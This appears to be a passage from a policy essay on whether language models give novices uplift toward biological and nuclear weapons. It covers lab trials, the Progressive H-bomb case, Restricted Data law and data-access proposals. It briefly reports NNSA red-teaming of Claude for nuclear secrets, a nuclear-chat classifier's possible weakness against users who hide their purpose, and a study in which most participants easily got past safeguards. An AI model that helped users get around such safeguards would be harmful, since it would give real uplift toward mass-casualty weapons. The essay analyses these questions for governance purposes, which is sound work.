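Novices with access to the models did slightly worse, but nine successes are too few to show that the models harmed performance or had no effect. Two more finishers in the model group would have made the difference positive. The P value of 0.76 means that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four, not that there is a 76% chance of zero effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

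Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It gave an estimated 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one above by coincidence.) The interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, which would mean a doubling. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gave the group "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for these models and novices. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but its size is unknown.

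The finer measures also mostly favored the model group, which had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. On the core task that most people passed, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

The two studies measured different things, because participants in the computer study could submit a model's answer unchanged, while those in the laboratory had to act on it and notice if it was wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

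### Whether practical skill is the barrier

Some people took the trial as support for the tacit knowledge objection, which holds that a model cannot supply know-how that is gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing. Peppin and colleagues had argued more broadly in December 2024 that information is an early step toward an attack, which also requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a means of release. They argued that even a large gain in information might leave an attack unlikely, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no study that connected access to information through a model with the later steps.

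The objection about the chain still holds, because the Active Site trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. But the finding that the models posed no immediate risk was based on tests of systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Writing for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills. These are the judgments of experienced laboratory scientists, and the Active Site trial supports them only in part. More than half of the internet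 group passed a core task that the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But fewer than 10% of each group completed all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

A November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that many novices had failed for another reason. It examined the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one core task. The task's first stage takes place entirely on a computer, where participants work out what to use and which method to follow. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

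But many of the 56 had requested several options, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted according to what each person actually did in their last attempt. They found that 27 had made the wrong selection and another four had chosen the wrong method:

60 − 27 − 4 = 29 participants with a workable plan

12/29 ≈ 41%

Success at the hands-on step was therefore at most 41%, rather than 21%. The true figure may be lower because the 31 people with unworkable plans might have failed at that step anyway, perhaps more often than the others. The recount changes the explanation for the failures, since about half of the people who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked at any level of skill, and the models had often given incorrect advice. It doesn't change the number who succeeded or, because it covers only the model group, the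 marginal difference.

A later model could help more people complete the task even if their manual skill stayed the same. Suppose a better model had given 54 of the 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of those 54 had succeeded at the bench. About 22 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The gain would be smaller if the people who needed the most help with the plan were also the least skilled at the bench.

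### What is known about 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts, and that the older models were much worse at handling poorly written prompts. The Active Site result therefore probably understates what a current model would add for a novice, though by an unknown amount. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work.

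Anthropic described the nearest substitute, a trial on paper, in its April 2026 system card (a technical report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet.

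No participant produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic cautioned that even a perfect score would leave a significant gap between protocol and execution. Results from groups this small are also noisy. For example, Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, had averaged 5.6 in a previous trial with slightly different conditions. The result is good evidence that a 2026 model can improve a trained biologist's written plan, but weak evidence about how much it would help beginners.

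Anthropic's classification of its models reflects this uncertainty. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use known weapons. It treats the model as if it could, but this is a precaution and does not measure marginal risk.

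Marginal risk also depends on which version of a model people can use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical research organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2. If the safeguards hold, a trial of a model without them would presumably overstate the marginal risk of the public version. Safeguards did not seem to hold well in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

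### Where the analogy with secrecy fits

This evidence fits the premise of the secrecy cases fairly well. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an AI specialist, planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the teams with plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model, so the exercise shows that generalists with a model can nearly match specialists with a model, but it does not measure what the model added.

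The analogy with state secrecy fails when someone has to act on the information. Once a foreign intelligence service works out which satellite took a photograph, the harm to the government is done, but a novice with a correct protocol still needs the skill, materials and equipment to carry it out. The compilation rule depends only on whether the combined items reveal something new, so it would treat the protocol and the finished product alike.

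It also fits poorly if a model supplies reasoning that none of its sources contains, because a new inference may not depend on any particular set of items. Anthropic's rating scale for expert testers distinguishes such reasoning from compilation. A score of 1 means a rudimentary synthesis of the published record, and a score of 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, for saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields, and none gave it a 4. On this evidence, the model mostly combines and explains what is already known, though the panel was small and worked for the developer.

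Selecting the right facts is harder for models than the strong form of the argument assumes. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and newer models may already do better.

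Beginners are less able to notice a model's mistakes. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview had concluded that it helps most in areas the user knows least about, but one of them cautioned that this impression may arise partly because people fail to recognise mistakes outside their own field.

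## Deciding whether to restrict the assembled result: the H-bomb case and proposals for AI

A government needs legal power to restrict dangerous information that a language model can assemble from public sources. Ordinary classification doesn't provide that power, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, and several proposals for AI borrow from that exception.

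### Restricted Data

Congress made the exception in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power into a category called Restricted Data. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes two unusual features of this category. First, information belongs to it from the moment someone creates it, without anyone having to decide that it does, and officials can only remove it. Second, the category includes information that the government neither owns nor controls. Under this "born secret" reading of the Act, a private person may work out a nuclear secret but may not pass it on to anyone who lacks authorisation to receive it.

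The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this arrangement while opening the field to commercial reactor builders. Under the 1946 Act, officials could declassify only data whose publication would not adversely affect the common defence. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication poses an "undue risk", which leaves officials more room for judgement.

The definition of Restricted Data depends on subject matter and contains no compilation test. Under the White House's compilation rule, by contrast, an official has to find an association that the separate items don't reveal. On the "born secret" reading, a paragraph on weapon design is Restricted Data whether its author copied it from a secret file or worked it out from library books, unless the government has already declassified the contents.

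John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, tested the point in 1976 by designing an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*

Such cases are rare, and most have ended quietly. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and Quist reports that the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium enrichment at the Commission's request. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that privately generated information about SILEX, a laser enrichment process, was Restricted Data. The Federation of American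 Scientists called that decision unique, then corrected itself after one official recalled a similar case involving another laser method and a former official recalled one involving fusion research in the early 1970s.

The SILEX decision followed a 1998 regulation under which only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, personally and in writing, can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. Classification is therefore less automatic in practice than in theory. A procedure like this can handle an occasional invention but would be unworkable for the output of a chatbot.

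### The *Progressive* case

The government has gone to court only once to control Restricted Data held by a private party who refused to comply. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article on how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the magazine sent the department a copy of the article on February 27, 1979, and asked the department to check its technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

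The government said that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also argued that the case did not depend on whether particular facts were public, because the danger lay in the "exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, the government could censor public-domain information if compiling it made it immediately dangerous. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, the government added that the material would be secret even if it was Morland's own original work. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the data and that other countries already had it or could get it.

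Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction after a hearing on March 26. He relied partly on Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe swore that the manuscript's design concepts did not appear in the public literature. Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. He was also sympathetic to the argument about combination, writing that even if some of the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones, ask the right questions and guess correctly. He compared this to G. I. Taylor calculating the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

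Warren found that some of the concepts in Morland's article were unpublished, so he didn't need to decide whether the government could suppress an article made entirely of public facts. The case is still often cited as if Morland had only joined public facts together, and Zhang and Henderson describe it roughly that way.

Warren's account of the harm was modest. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industrial base and a group of skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build a bomb sooner. This is an argument about marginal risk, although he gave no estimate of how much time a country would save.

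Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that error could be corrected later. Wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation. This "disparity of risk" argument is the least convincing part of the opinion, because it weighs how bad each error would be but not how likely. Almost any restriction would pass such a test if an official could describe a large enough catastrophe. Warren also went from saying that publication *could* speed up a weapons programme to finding that it *would* cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage". Those words come from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case mainly because the documents were historical and no statute comparable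 to the Atomic Energy Act forbade their publication.

The injunction did not suppress the information for long. Another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing similar material, and the government dropped its case. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 without ruling on the merits. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, as Parker (2009) records in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The magazine had been aiming for its May issue, so the litigation delayed publication by about six months.

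No appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to silence someone who never had access to official secrets, or whether public facts can become Restricted Data when an outsider combines them. Warren's opinion does not bind other courts.

### Applying the Act to language models

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that produces instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, and that its developer faces a high chance of liability even if the model drew everything from public sources. The Act's text seems to cover such output, but "high chance" looks too strong when the only decision on the point comes from one trial judge, who also found that the article contained unpublished concepts.

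When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be secret. Open models raise a harder question because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and run it without the filter. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves might be "born secret" from the moment training encoded the information. A developer could then hold Restricted Data without knowing it, and publishing the model could be an unlawful disclosure that nobody could take back.

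Liability also depends on what the developer knew. The Act punishes someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. In *Progressive*, Warren seemed to infer "reason to believe" from the article's harmfulness. Zhang and Henderson point out that a court could draw the same inference about AI developers, particularly those that have warned publicly about nuclear risks from their models. That would be an unfortunate rule, since a company could reduce its legal exposure by testing less and disclosing less of what it found.

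The First Amendment is a further obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that enforcing a classification scheme for AI research against publication would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and they doubt that speculative risks, even existential ones, would be enough. They still support the policy and want lawmakers to prepare for a legal challenge. They think a licensing system for releasing models would fare better in court if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and required the government to justify each refusal. They also expect courts to protect text that people write with a model's help, but to give model weights little or no protection.

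*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and uses Restricted Data as a precedent for controlling research into AI algorithms. It acknowledges that the constitutionality of privately created secrets is unresolved, and proposes a regulator to decide, day by day, where the boundary lies. This would make the rule clearer, but it would not settle whether the government may forbid a researcher to publish an original idea. The proposal would also restrict knowledge of how to build AI, a much wider subject than the weapons information a model might produce.

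Zhang and Henderson end by doubting their own starting point. They write that if an average person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on what happens downstream. The 1979 case supports them, because an injunction against one magazine did not bind others who could do the same work, and many more people can do it if it consists of asking a model.

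### Testing models against real secrets

Long before any lawsuit, a developer faces the problem that it cannot tell whether an answer contains a nuclear secret unless it knows the secret. In April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began trying to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous information. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company did not disclose the findings.

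In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that separates harmful nuclear conversations from ordinary ones, such as those about reactors. Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) that it was right 96% of the time in testing. Anthropic was already running it on Claude's traffic by then, according to FedScoop. The classifier may be less accurate when users try to hide their purpose.

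Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, called the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. But models can do more than repeat what they have read, and according to the mosaic argument, someone without access can derive the secret, which is what the government feared from Phillips. Khlaaf is still right to ask whether Claude could actually do it. The NNSA's tests presumably bear on that question, but outsiders can't see the results, which puts them in much the same position as a judge reading a sealed affidavit about what an adversary might piece together.

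### Proposals for biology

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. A university that discovers something alarming about a virus can generally publish it unless a contract, a funding condition or a more specific law prevents it. The Federation of American Scientists had already warned in its brief in the *Progressive* case that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. Warren also concluded that the harm from publishing the H-bomb article would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. A court that accepted this reasoning could stop a dangerous biology paper, but the government would have to learn of the paper first and prove the harm each time.

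The most detailed recent proposal would control data before anyone publishes it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers general sequence and structure data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The top level covers data on variants with enhanced dangerous properties, from virus families likely to cause human pandemics. Users would face stricter checks at each higher level, and at the top two they would work inside a "trusted research environment", where approved scientists bring their code to the data and take away only checked results.

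The framework mainly concerns specialised models trained on biological sequences, rather than chatbots trained on textbooks. The evidence that data matters to such models is fairly good. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on related viral tasks. When other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting withheld viral sequences. Leaving data out therefore limits what a model can do, but someone with the weights and the data can restore at least some of the lost ability.

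Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to new data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them, and scientists would classify their projects before collecting data. Reviews would have guaranteed deadlines, and scientists would have a right of appeal. These two safeguards respond to problems with existing privacy controls on genetic data, under which committees can take months to answer a request and scientists often have no appeal. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants, but would exempt data on pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

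Bloomfield and colleagues also define their levels with a phrase they criticise as too vague in existing policies. Those policies ask scientists whether a danger is "reasonably anticipated", and the proposed levels depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn. The Board is supposed to turn this into objective rules listing virus families, types of data and quantities. Those rules would be easier to follow than the compilation test, but quantity is a crude measure of what a model could infer. The researchers also say the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequence data alone.

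Two other proposals focus on users' access to AI models and tools. *BioTIER* (2026) identifies a narrow group of the highest-risk topics that developers would exclude from training and models would refuse to discuss with general users. Verified researchers would get wider access, and everyone could ask about ordinary biology. A January 2026 framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative would base access to each biological AI tool on the risk it poses. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this framework with the data proposals.

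All of these remain proposals. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes the safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary and finds no comprehensive federal system for reviewing the models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Government testing against classified threat information would address the same problem in biology as in nuclear physics. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that developers need this information from the government to build meaningful safeguards.

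In August the NSCEB (2026), the national commission on biotechnology, listed five bipartisan bills before Congress that reflect its recommendations. One, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would strengthen the screening of DNA orders. Another, the Web of Biological Data Act, would give researchers a single entry point to high-quality biological data (Ripon Advance, *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026). The two aims are compatible, but easier access to data makes it more important to decide which data to leave out.

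### Choosing where to apply a control

A government or developer can intervene at five points between a scattered fact and a weapon. The ratings of cost below are rough judgements.

| Point of control | What it could stop | Cost to research | Whether a mistake is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source facts | Every later use, by people or models, if the facts are still unpublished | High: slower sharing and more review | Officials can lift a restriction, but nobody can recall a publication |
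| Training data | A model learning a narrow subject, though not looking it up later | Moderate: weaker models for that subject | Developers can retrain a model; so can outsiders who have its weights and the data |
| Model weights | Private copies without safeguards | Moderate to high: less local use and independent study | A developer can release weights later but cannot recall them |
| Outputs | Dangerous answers from a model that a company hosts | Low to moderate: some legitimate questions refused | A company can change a filter quickly, but users keep earlier answers |
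| Physical materials | Acting on the knowledge, whatever its source | Low to moderate: checks and delays on orders | Officials can change the rules, but suppliers may not recover a shipment |

Withholding a result before publication has sometimes worked. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement that mattered for building reactors. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war relying on a substitute material they never had enough of. Quist thinks the American result, if published, might have significantly changed the German programme. But the physicists were withholding a single unpublished number that few laboratories could then produce. Much of the biology that worries people today is already in print, and restricting it now would burden honest researchers while existing copies stayed in circulation.

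Controls on training data are less burdensome, but they do little if the model can search the web and read what its developer left out. Withholding weights preserves the other safeguards, because a company can only filter a model that it runs, but it also prevents outside scientists from freely inspecting or adapting the model. Developers can no longer withhold the weights of models they have already released. Output filters are the easiest control to adjust, and developers can set them to give verified researchers fuller answers than other users. The compilation problem applies to filters too, because a user can combine answers that are each permitted.

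Physical controls have the widest reach because they apply whether a person learned from a model, a textbook or a colleague. The nuclear precedent supports them, since a country needed materials and an industrial base as well as knowledge to build a hydrogen bomb, and those barriers remained after Morland's article appeared. The equivalent barriers in biology are lower. The Belfer Center reports that they are weakening and that American screening rules do not bind all private suppliers of synthetic DNA.

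Screening has its own mosaic problem, because a buyer can divide an order so that no single supplier sees anything alarming. The Belfer Center therefore recommends a central system that would combine the orders and look for the pattern. In this case the defender has to assemble the pieces, which requires suppliers to share their customers' commercially sensitive orders with whoever runs the system.
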